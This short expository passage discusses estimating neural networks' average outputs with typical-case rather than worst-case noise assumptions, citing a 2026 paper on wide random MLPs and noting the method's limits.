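Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with typical-case ones, which would give up certainty for tighter results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives some reason to think this can work. Its method calculates how the weights transform the input distribution, and estimates a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling. The paper conjectures that such calculations can match any other way of estimating, given the history of the network's training. So far the result covers only wide networks with random weights, and the method gives an estimate for one declared distribution, not a guarantee.
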